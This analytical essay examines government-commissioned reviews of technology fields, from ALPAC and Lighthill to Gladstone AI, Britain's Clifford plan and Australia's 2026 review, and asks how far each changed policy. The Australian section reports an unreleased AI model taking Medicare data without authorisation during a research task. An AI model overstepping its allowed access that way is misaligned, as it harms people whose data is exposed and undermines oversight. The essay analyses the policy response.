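In the autumn of 2022, the US State Department commissioned a report on the risks of advanced AI from Gladstone AI, a firm founded by the brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris. GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction* describes it as a four-person firm founded in 2021 to write such reports and brief officials. VentureBeat's *Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines* dates the start of the work to October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the department was not reacting to the public excitement over ChatGPT.

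Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) based the plan in *Defense in Depth* largely on conversations with more than 200 people. According to Claims Journal (2024), these included officials in the United States, Britain and Canada, staff of cloud computing companies and AI safety organisations, security specialists, and "formal and informal contacts" at the leading AI companies. *Defense in Depth* warned mainly that people could use AI as a weapon or lose control of it.

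Their plan had four steps:

1. The government would set up interim safeguards, including export controls on the supply chain for advanced AI, to slow events down.
2. It would use the time to build basic oversight and its own expertise.
3. Congress would create a legal regime for AI development under a new regulatory agency.
4. The United States would extend the regime to other countries.

The title is a security term for several overlapping controls, so that the failure of one does not cause the others to fail. The order of the steps also mattered, because all the later steps depended on the time the interim controls were supposed to provide.

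Interviews were a reasonable way to learn things that companies did not publish, such as how well they guarded their models or what their staff feared, but they are poor evidence of how likely a disaster is. Harris and colleagues chose whom to talk to, and people who work on AI safety or security are more likely than others to be worried about it. According to GZERO Media, the interviewers asked people which risks kept them up at night, a question that invites alarming answers. Anyone with raters and a stopwatch could repeat Carroll's experiment for ALPAC, but a critic of *Defense in Depth* cannot check informal conversations and has to trust the interviewers' account.

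Gladstone's independence is open to doubt because its business was advising governments on AI risk, and it stood to gain if they took the risk more seriously. The State Department did not control the report's conclusions, and the front page carries a disclaimer that they are not the department's views. The firm's founders may have set it up because they were already worried about AI, in which case the conclusions reflect their convictions more than their interests. Either way, the department had a fair idea of what the report would conclude.

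Readers who already shared the plan's concerns praised it most warmly. In *AI Safety Action Plan*, a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who work on AI safety, one reader called the plan detailed and concrete after reading the executive summary and skimming the rest.

The department that paid for the report could not carry out most of its recommendations, because the Commerce Department runs export controls on chips and only Congress can create a regulatory agency. Gladstone AI therefore took its case to Congress with a policy guide and briefings. To promote them, it quoted Steve Bunnell, a former adviser at the Department of Homeland Security, who said the firm had prepared the department's leaders for generative AI before ChatGPT. His testimonial shows that officials listened to Gladstone, but it concerns briefings that came before the report.

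Congress did not create the agency. The United States later tightened its controls on AI chips, but this is weak evidence of the report's influence because it had begun restricting sales to China in October 2022, when Gladstone was only starting work. President Biden's main order on AI also came before the report, in October 2023, and President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. *Defense in Depth* can safely be credited only with publicity and some access to officials.

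### Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan

Within days of winning the July 2024 election, the Labour government asked Matt Clifford for a plan to take advantage of AI. Clifford was a technology investor who chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public body that funds ambitious research, and he had helped organise the Bletchley summit. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, wanted to know how Britain could build a competitive AI industry and get people to use AI widely, according to Taylor Wessing's *UK government's AI SWOT analysis is heavily in favour of AI opportunities* (2025). The safety of the most capable models was at most a secondary part of the request.

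The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, published on 13 January 2025, has 50 recommendations. Whittaker's *UK AI Opportunities Action Plan and government response published* groups them under three aims: laying the foundations for AI, spreading its use, and building up British AI companies. The main measures were "AI Growth Zones", where developers would get faster planning decisions for data centres, and a twentyfold increase in public computing capacity, beginning with a new supercomputer.

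Ministers could act on most of this through budgets and planning policy, without waiting for a long inquiry or a new law. They published their response on the same day. Research Connect's *Policy* reports that the prime minister, Keir Starmer, promised to take forward all 50 recommendations. Wiggin's *AI Opportunities Action Plan is published* counts 47 that the government agreed to and three that it either partly accepted or was already consulting on. Clifford then became Starmer's adviser on AI opportunities and helped carry out his own plan, as Brian Oakley had done with Alvey's.

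This quick agreement suggests that ministers and Clifford had settled much of the content before publication. The plan may have changed which projects the government chose and how fast it moved, but Labour had commissioned it to promote AI and would have promoted AI without it. In this respect it resembles Alvey's report more than Lighthill's.

Clifford's plan recommended that the government keep supporting and expanding the AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models. In *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), the minister for AI told Parliament that, by the institute's measurements, the length of cyber tasks that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. The minister said the newest models had done much better than that trend.

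The legal side of safety made less progress. Labour had promised rules for the most powerful models, but BCLP (2025) complained that its response to Clifford did not make clear what they would be. Twenty-two months later, *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026), a report by MPs, listed ten gaps in British law. The government had no statutory power to inspect a model or to stop its release, and developers had no general duty to report incidents or let outsiders verify their safety claims. California had legislated on incident reports and whistleblowers, though narrowly, more than a year earlier.

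The plan did little to cause these gaps, because the previous Conservative government had also chosen not to legislate. But the plan did make growth the measure of success for AI policy. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) describes the government's approach as focused on the benefits for growth, though with important steps to reduce some risks, especially to national security. Both parliamentary committees chose their own subjects, and ministers must reply to them but can reject their proposals.

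The same government acted quickly on a review of AI safety in a single sector. A doctor-led commission on the regulation of AI in healthcare published its final report on 10 September 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI*). By early October ministers had accepted all 44 of its recommendations (Patient Safety Learning, 2026, *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission*). Medicine already had a regulator that could put the recommendations into practice, but Britain has no equivalent for frontier AI.

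### Australia's review after the Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model working on an internet research task entered a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and took information without authorisation. The information has since become public. OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until September. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the model's conduct and its own slow response.

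The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) opened a review that month. In its *Terms of Reference*, released on 24 September, PM&C asked whether the country's laws, agencies and information-sharing arrangements were fit for such incidents. Officials wrote the review themselves, with help from the national cyber security coordinator, the Australian Signals Directorate (an intelligence and cyber security agency), the Australian AI Safety Institute and Services Australia, which runs the affected website. They knew the events first-hand, but some were judging their own agencies.

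PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident* nevertheless found fault with the government, concluding that officials had good procedures for malicious attacks but not for an AI system that caused a breach nobody had intended. Officials were slow to consider what the breach meant for policy because they were unsure whether it was a new kind of incident. The reviewers also found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. They expected more incidents, and cited later ones at OpenAI and Anthropic outside Australia.

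The review made 18 recommendations. PM&C wanted the government to consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time, to exchange staff with AI companies, and to encourage those companies to do research and safety work in Australia. It also suggested considering a new criminal offence for companies whose models do harm that they did not take reasonable steps to prevent.

On 10 November, less than seven weeks after the terms of reference came out, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that the government had accepted every recommendation. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that he also promised an AI safety regulator with power to impose significant penalties, and that the AI Safety Institute would assess models. According to White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*,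 developers would have to maintain security controls throughout a model's life, allow independent evaluation, publish safety frameworks and report incidents quickly.

The reporting rule would be broader than California's SB 53. It would cover "misaligned behavior", meaning conduct that conflicts with the developer's intentions, according to Associated Press' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). SB 53 was already in force when the model entered the Medicare site, but OpenAI would probably not have had to report the breach in its home state because nobody died or was injured, unless the model had also deceived the company in a way that materially increased a catastrophic risk.

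It is harder to say how much of the Australian plan came from the review. The government was already developing national AI standards, which the review was meant to inform. The terms of reference also specifically covered reporting duties and penalties, so they implied some of the answers. The officials recommended only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting, but on the day ministers released the recommendations, they announced that they would legislate for it. They had probably reached that view while the review was still under way. They acted because of the breach, and the review gave them a detailed list of measures within weeks.

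The government at first withheld the full text, which Albanese attributed to national security, making it difficult for outsiders to test the recommendations before ministers committed to them. It published the text later. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people able to test high-risk models and investigate serious incidents. Ministers had not yet set the size of the penalties. Parliament still has to pass the new standards, so the review has changed the government's policy but not yet the law.

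## What made the reviews decisive, and whether they were right

The table compares the cases on whether the review changed the field's funding and whether it was right, because neither guarantees the other. It includes the Mansfield Amendment, although Congress passed it before anyone had reviewed a project.

| Case | Commissioner | Question | Reviewers' relation to the field | Lever | Documented change | Verdict in hindsight |
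|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALPAC, 1966 | Defense Department, CIA and NSF | What to do about machine translation | Two disillusioned former researchers; others from nearby fields | Grant renewals | Most American research money gone for a decade or more, after earlier cuts | Right on quality, too narrow on need |
| Project Hindsight, 1966–69 | Pentagon | What weapons had gained from research | Mostly the Pentagon's own scientists and engineers | None | None traced | Sound on improvements to weapons, not on the worth of basic research |
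| Mansfield Amendment, 1969 | US Congress | Whether each project served a military function | Officials who had funded the projects | A law on spending | The services rejected 434 of about 6,600 projects; a much larger fall followed, mostly for other reasons | Later losses of scientists and research count against it |
| Rothschild, 1971 | British ministers | Who should choose and pay for government research | Former chairman of one of the councils | Transfers between budgets | Less than a fifth of the councils' spending; the medical share went back in 1981 | Right on accountability, wrong that all applied research has a customer |
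| Lighthill, 1973 | Science Research Council | A personal view of AI | Outsider | Grant committees' votes | British AI stopped expanding; no yearly figures | Right on the programs of 1972, wrong on several forecasts |
| Alvey, 1982 | British technology minister | Whether to fund joint computing research | Mostly firms that stood to gain | Ministers' spending decision | About £200 million of public money, some of it perhaps coming anyway | Right that computing mattered, wrong about the Japanese threat |
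| Lax, 1982 | NSF and Defense Department | What large-scale computing scientists needed | Users, some of whom later ran the new centres | NSF's budget | Five centres and a network | Mostly right on need |
| Gladstone AI, 2024 | US State Department | Risks of advanced AI | Firm that advises governments on AI risk | None within the department's control | None traced | Too early to say |
| International AI Safety Report, from 2024 | Governments at the Bletchley summit | What researchers know about AI risks | Mostly researchers in the field | None | No law or budget traced | Too low on AI's progress |
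| Clifford, 2025 | British government | How to gain from AI | Technology investor | Budgets and planning policy | Ministers took up nearly all 50 recommendations | Too early to say |
| California, 2025 | State governor | How to govern frontier AI | Academics and the head of a think tank | State law | SB 53 repeated five of the eight principles | Too early to say |
| Australia, 2026 | Prime minister's department | Whether laws and agencies could handle an AI breach | Officials, some of them judging their own agencies | Planned legislation | Ministers accepted all 18 recommendations; no law yet | Too early to say |

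### Six explanations of influence

Twelve cases are too few for statistics, but one clear counterexample is enough to show that a condition does not determine the outcome by itself.

A field with one dominant funder has no other major source of money when that funder loses interest. American machine translation was nearly in this position, because three agencies paid for most of it, coordinated their grants and jointly requested a single report. The National Research Council credits part of the success of American computing research to the variety of agencies that funded it, which together covered many technical approaches. But a dominant funder can also decide not to cut a field. The Pentagon was the dominant funder of the research that Project Hindsight examined, and it did not adopt Isenson's ratio.

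A commissioner that controls the money can act without persuading anyone else. The Science Research Council could turn down AI applications after Lighthill's report, whereas the State Department needed Congress and the Commerce Department to carry out Gladstone's plan. But controlling the money doesn't always change how it is spent. In the medical part of Rothschild's reform, ministers moved the money they controlled, but the health department's doctors then let the Medical Research Council spend it much as before.

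The best evidence that a narrow question makes a review more influential comes from outside science policy. Tama, in *Terrorism and National Security Reform* (2011), examined all 51 American commissions on national security that reported between the start of the Reagan administration and the end of 2006. Commissions with narrow mandates had more influence than those with broad ones. Tama argues that members with a narrow task find it easier to agree and to campaign for their recommendations. ALPAC fits this pattern, since the agencies asked about one technology, but Rothschild does not. His question covered all the research the government paid for, and ministers still announced the transfers within eight months of his report. The breadth may have done no harm because he had no fellow members to disagree with. Tama's data leave out one-person reports and panels set up by standing bodies such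 as the National Research Council, so his findings apply to most of these cases only by analogy.

A simple verdict is easier to repeat. In Holsti, Dahl and colleagues (2012), *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16*, a set of reviews of Tama's book, Erik Dahl suggests that commissions may do better if they can reduce their advice to a few ideas. He cites William Webster, a former head of the FBI and CIA, who explained one commission's lack of influence by saying, "We didn't have one big recommendation to get people's attention." Rothschild's rule about customers and contractors was that kind of recommendation. Hindsight's finding that undirected science accounted for well under 1 per cent of the events behind the weapons was also very quotable, but nobody has traced a budget cut to it. A simple verdict may affect what people remember more than what they do. Few people remember, for example, that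 Pierce's committee wanted more money for linguistics.

ALPAC was decisive partly because the agencies had a cheaper alternative. They could stop paying for research and still buy their translations from people. Lax's panel thought expanding existing computer centres would be the quickest option and perhaps the cheapest, but the NSF built five new ones. A cheaper substitute probably matters more when the funder wants a product, as the translation agencies did, than when it wants to build up a research community.

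The last condition is a decline already under way. Air Force spending on machine translation had fallen sharply before the agencies asked for advice. In Lighthill's case, however, applications for AI research were rising, and a specialist panel had urged the council to encourage the field. Alvey's committee reversed a planned decline, as the research council had expected to cut its support for microelectronics by a quarter.

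ALPAC meets all six conditions, which probably helps explain why it became the standard example of a review that ended a field. It also means the case cannot show which condition mattered.

### Crises and routine decisions

Tama found that a crisis, which he defines as a disaster or a government scandal, was the most important condition for a commission's influence. A crisis makes the existing policy unpopular, so politicians look for a proposal to adopt. McDowall's *Learning from the Cyberspace Solarium Commission* reports that commissions the executive branch set up after a crisis had about half of their recommendations put into effect, while commissions without a crisis had about 31 per cent fully adopted. The difference is considerable, but nearly a third is still a respectable rate, given that people expect commissions' recommendations to be ignored.

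Britain offers a rough test, because two committees asked the same government to fund the same field four years apart. Alvey's committee reported in 1982, amid alarm about Japan, and the government provided about £200 million. The IT 86 committee wanted to extend the programme, but the government funded only a much smaller successor. Alarm about Japan had faded by then, which fits Tama's theory. But the second committee also asked for much more money, and the first programme's commercial results were hard to see.

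A few officials could carry out the verdicts of ALPAC, Rothschild and Lighthill through decisions they had to take anyway, and no disaster or scandal preceded any of the three. Research grants lapse unless somebody renews them, and the British government had to divide up its science budget every year. Expansion usually needs a fresh decision to spend, so someone has to push for it. For Alvey, the push came from the large electronics firms and the Japanese threat, and for Lax it came from scientists in many disciplines who wanted the same machines. If this explanation is right, a review that recommends a cut has an advantage over an equally good one that recommends growth.

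### Reports that support a decision already made

Governments commission reports for other reasons besides learning something. Boswell (2008), in *The Political Functions of Expert Knowledge*, distinguishes three uses of expert knowledge. An organisation may use it to do its work better (instrumental use), to show that it is competent and entitled to run a policy (legitimacy), or to support a position it already holds in a dispute (substantiation).

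Boswell also suggests how to tell these uses apart. Officials who want to apply the findings will follow the research closely and care little about publicity. If they want legitimacy, they will publicise the research widely but need not connect it closely to their decisions. If they want support in a dispute, they will choose topics relevant to it and publicise the findings selectively.

By these signs, much of Project Hindsight looks like substantiation. The Pentagon ordered it after a congressional committee had questioned the department's research, softened a passage that other agencies disliked, and restricted the final report until 1970. Clifford's plan also fits, because ministers had promised growth through AI before they asked him how to achieve it. The International AI Safety Report comes closer to legitimacy, since governments launch it at summits and no particular decision depends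 on it. ALPAC is harder to place, because the agencies seem to have wanted practical advice but some had already begun to cut funding.

The signs are only a rough guide, and one report can serve several purposes. Boswell tested the theory on a single case, immigration policy in the European Commission, which she chose partly because symbolic uses were likely there.

Officials have most influence over the answer when they write the question. The LSE GV314 Group, in *Evaluation under contract*, surveyed 204 British academics who had done commissioned research for the government, mostly evaluations of its policies. The share of reports that supported the policy varied with who had set the research questions:

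| Who set the questions | Reports | Share supporting the policy (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers alone | 43 | 23 |
| Government alone | 80 | 50 |
| Both together | 44 | 57 |

Pressure at the drafting stage seemed to matter much less. About half of the academics said officials had asked for substantial changes to their findings, and most of those reached a compromise. Their reports were only slightly more favourable than those of academics officials had left alone, and the difference could be due to chance. The academics were describing their own independence, so they may have understated how far they gave way. Officials may also leave the questions open mainly on subjects where they have less at stake, which would explain part of the gap in the table.

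The finding fits the older cases. The three American agencies did not need to influence Pierce's draft, because judging machine translation as a way to meet their own practical needs already made a harsh verdict likely. In Lighthill's case, Agar found that the research council gave its steer at the start. Governments have good reason to be this careful. Hesstvedt, who studied expert commissions in Norway, notes that experts can help a government design good policy but can also recommend something it does not want. Only 4 per cent of the British academics thought that ministers would act on evidence that went against the ministers' own views.

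Current events also influence advisers. Roger Needham had broadly agreed with Lighthill in 1973. In October 1982, after the Tokyo meeting and Alvey's report, he and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer wrote a paper on British AI research that, Agar notes, recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities. Needham may have changed his mind because the research had improved, or because the government was now looking for ways to support it.

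A report commissioned for political reasons can still change policy. In 2004 President George W. Bush set up a commission on intelligence failures over Iraqi weapons, mainly to relieve political pressure. It made 74 proposals, and within about two years it had led to a new national security branch in the FBI and a new division of the Justice Department. Tama interviewed officials who said that neither change would have happened without the report. One was a senior FBI official who acknowledged that the bureau had opposed the new branch, so his account is more convincing than a commissioner's would be.

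### Accuracy by kind of judgment

The reviewers were most reliable on the current state of their fields. Pierce's committee was right that machine translation was poor, Lighthill was right that general-purpose programs performed badly, and Lax's panel was right that American universities lacked supercomputers. Outsiders could check these claims by reading the output, running the program or counting the machines, so even reviewers with a stake in the answer, like several on Lax's panel, could not easily get them wrong.

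Forecasts have a much worse record, and the errors run in both directions. Georgetown's Macdonald, and Lehmann and Stachowitz in Texas, expected good machine translation within a few years and were wrong by decades. Lighthill thought handwriting recognition was out of reach, and the International AI Safety Report has repeatedly underestimated what AI could do. The pace of the field seems to matter more than whether forecasters are enthusiasts or outsiders, since the AI report underestimated progress even though its writers are neither outsiders nor sceptics. Practitioners in the 1960s expected a breakthrough that did not come, while AI systems in the 2020s improve faster than a consensus can form.

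The reviewers' estimates of need were accurate for the users they had in mind, at the prices of the time. Pierce's committee was right about American officials in the 1960s but did not consider that translation might become almost free. Lax's panel guessed correctly that scientists would use far more computing if somebody else paid. Alvey's committee hardly examined need, which partly explains the weak sales that followed. A survey of present demand is a poor guide to future demand for a technology whose main effect may be to lower the price.

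Later events can show whether a funding arrangement worked, but they can't prove who should pay. Some of these arrangements, including Mansfield's full plan and Rothschild's scheme for medicine, never had a proper trial. The geological survey is better evidence against Rothschild's rule because the reform did take effect there.

The judgments that changed budgets most were often the weaker ones, about how a field would progress and whether its technology was needed, because funders wanted to know what they would get for their money.

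### Why a wrong cut is hard to see

A government that wrongly funds a field leaves evidence, such as accounts to audit, former managers to interview, and sometimes a product that nobody wanted. Alvey's evaluators could study more than 300 projects and report which had succeeded. Critics could compare the $20 million spent on machine translation with the translations it produced, even if they disagreed about the total.

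When a government wrongly cuts a field, most of the loss is hard to see, such as proposals that nobody wrote and students who chose another subject. The people affected usually find other work, which hides the loss further. The National Research Council counts 6 American university departments of computer science and engineering in 1965 and 56 in 1975, so a capable researcher who lost a machine translation grant in 1966 could move into a growing discipline. The researcher's later successes would then be recorded in another field.

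Time adds to the difficulty, because the officials responsible for a cut have usually retired before anyone can see what was lost because of it. Gross and colleagues published their study of the Pentagon's retreat from universities more than half a century after the retreat began.

A funding cut can also make the review behind it look right, because a field without money produces few results, and a later reviewer may take that as proof that the field had little to offer. Machine translation avoided this because Canada, Japan and the European Communities continued the research, which provided a better comparison than most fields have.

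The same lack of evidence allows a field's defenders to exaggerate. Nobody can disprove a claim that more money would have brought a breakthrough, and researchers who lost their grants have reason to believe it. Steady funding for machine translation in other countries did not produce good general translation in those years either, which is a reason to be cautious about such claims. Wrong cuts probably did more harm than the record shows, but how much more differs by field and cannot be determined from it.

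### Reviews that nobody acted on

The older reviews in the table are all famous, most of them because something changed soon afterwards, so generalising from them would overestimate how much reviews matter. Results across a wider sample are mixed. Tama cites a 1975 study by Thomas Wolanin, who followed 99 American commissions and found that the government acted on an important recommendation from about half of them. Amy Zegart reviewed twelve studies of American intelligence and counterterrorism from the decade before the attacks of September 2001. Most reached similar conclusions about reorganisation, but little changed.

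The Pentagon's reviews of its own software are the best-documented failures. The *Report of the Task Force on Military Software*, issued in 1987 by the Defense Science Board, which advises the secretary of defense, made 38 recommendations on how to buy and manage military software. It opens with the complaint that most earlier recommendations had not been carried out, and continues: "If the military software problem is real, it is not perceived as urgent."

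Thirteen years later, in *Report of the Defense Science Board Task Force on Defense Software*, Hansen and Nesbit (2000) reviewed the 1987 report and five later studies, which together made 134 recommendations. They judged that the Pentagon had put three into practice and written another 18 into policy. It had done neither with the other 113, including proposals from 1987 to reward contractors for quality and to train staff better. Hansen and Nesbit called this perhaps their most relevant finding, and repeated the complaint from 1987 because they could not improve on it.

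The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) reprints a list of 15 studies and articles on defense software and its workforce, published between 1982 and 2019. In the last of these, the Defense Innovation Board (2019) wrote that the 1987 study had "pretty much said it all". Two advisory boards made 17 new recommendations in 2018 and 2019. By 2023 the Pentagon had fully or substantially carried out four of them, according to auditors cited by Defense One (2023).

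These reviews had several of the supposed advantages. The Pentagon commissioned most of them, controlled the money and asked about one subject. But no single official could carry out the advice by declining to renew a grant, because thousands of programme managers and contractors would have had to change how they worked. There was also no crisis, as the 1987 task force recognised.

It is less certain that the advice was right. Successive panels agreed, but they drew on similar experts and read one another's reports. Hansen and Nesbit wanted the Pentagon to adopt more commercial practices, yet concluded that commercial and military software projects seemed to fail about equally often. They also judged for themselves which recommendations the Pentagon had carried out, and wanting their advice to be heard gave them some reason to be strict.

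Some reviews are ignored at first and influence policy later. In early 2001 a commission led by the former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman warned of attacks on American soil and proposed a homeland security agency. According to *Terrorism and National Security Reform*, the New York Times published no articles on the report, and President Bush and Vice President Cheney both declined a briefing. After the attacks that September, the commission's proposal helped to shape the Department of Homeland Security.
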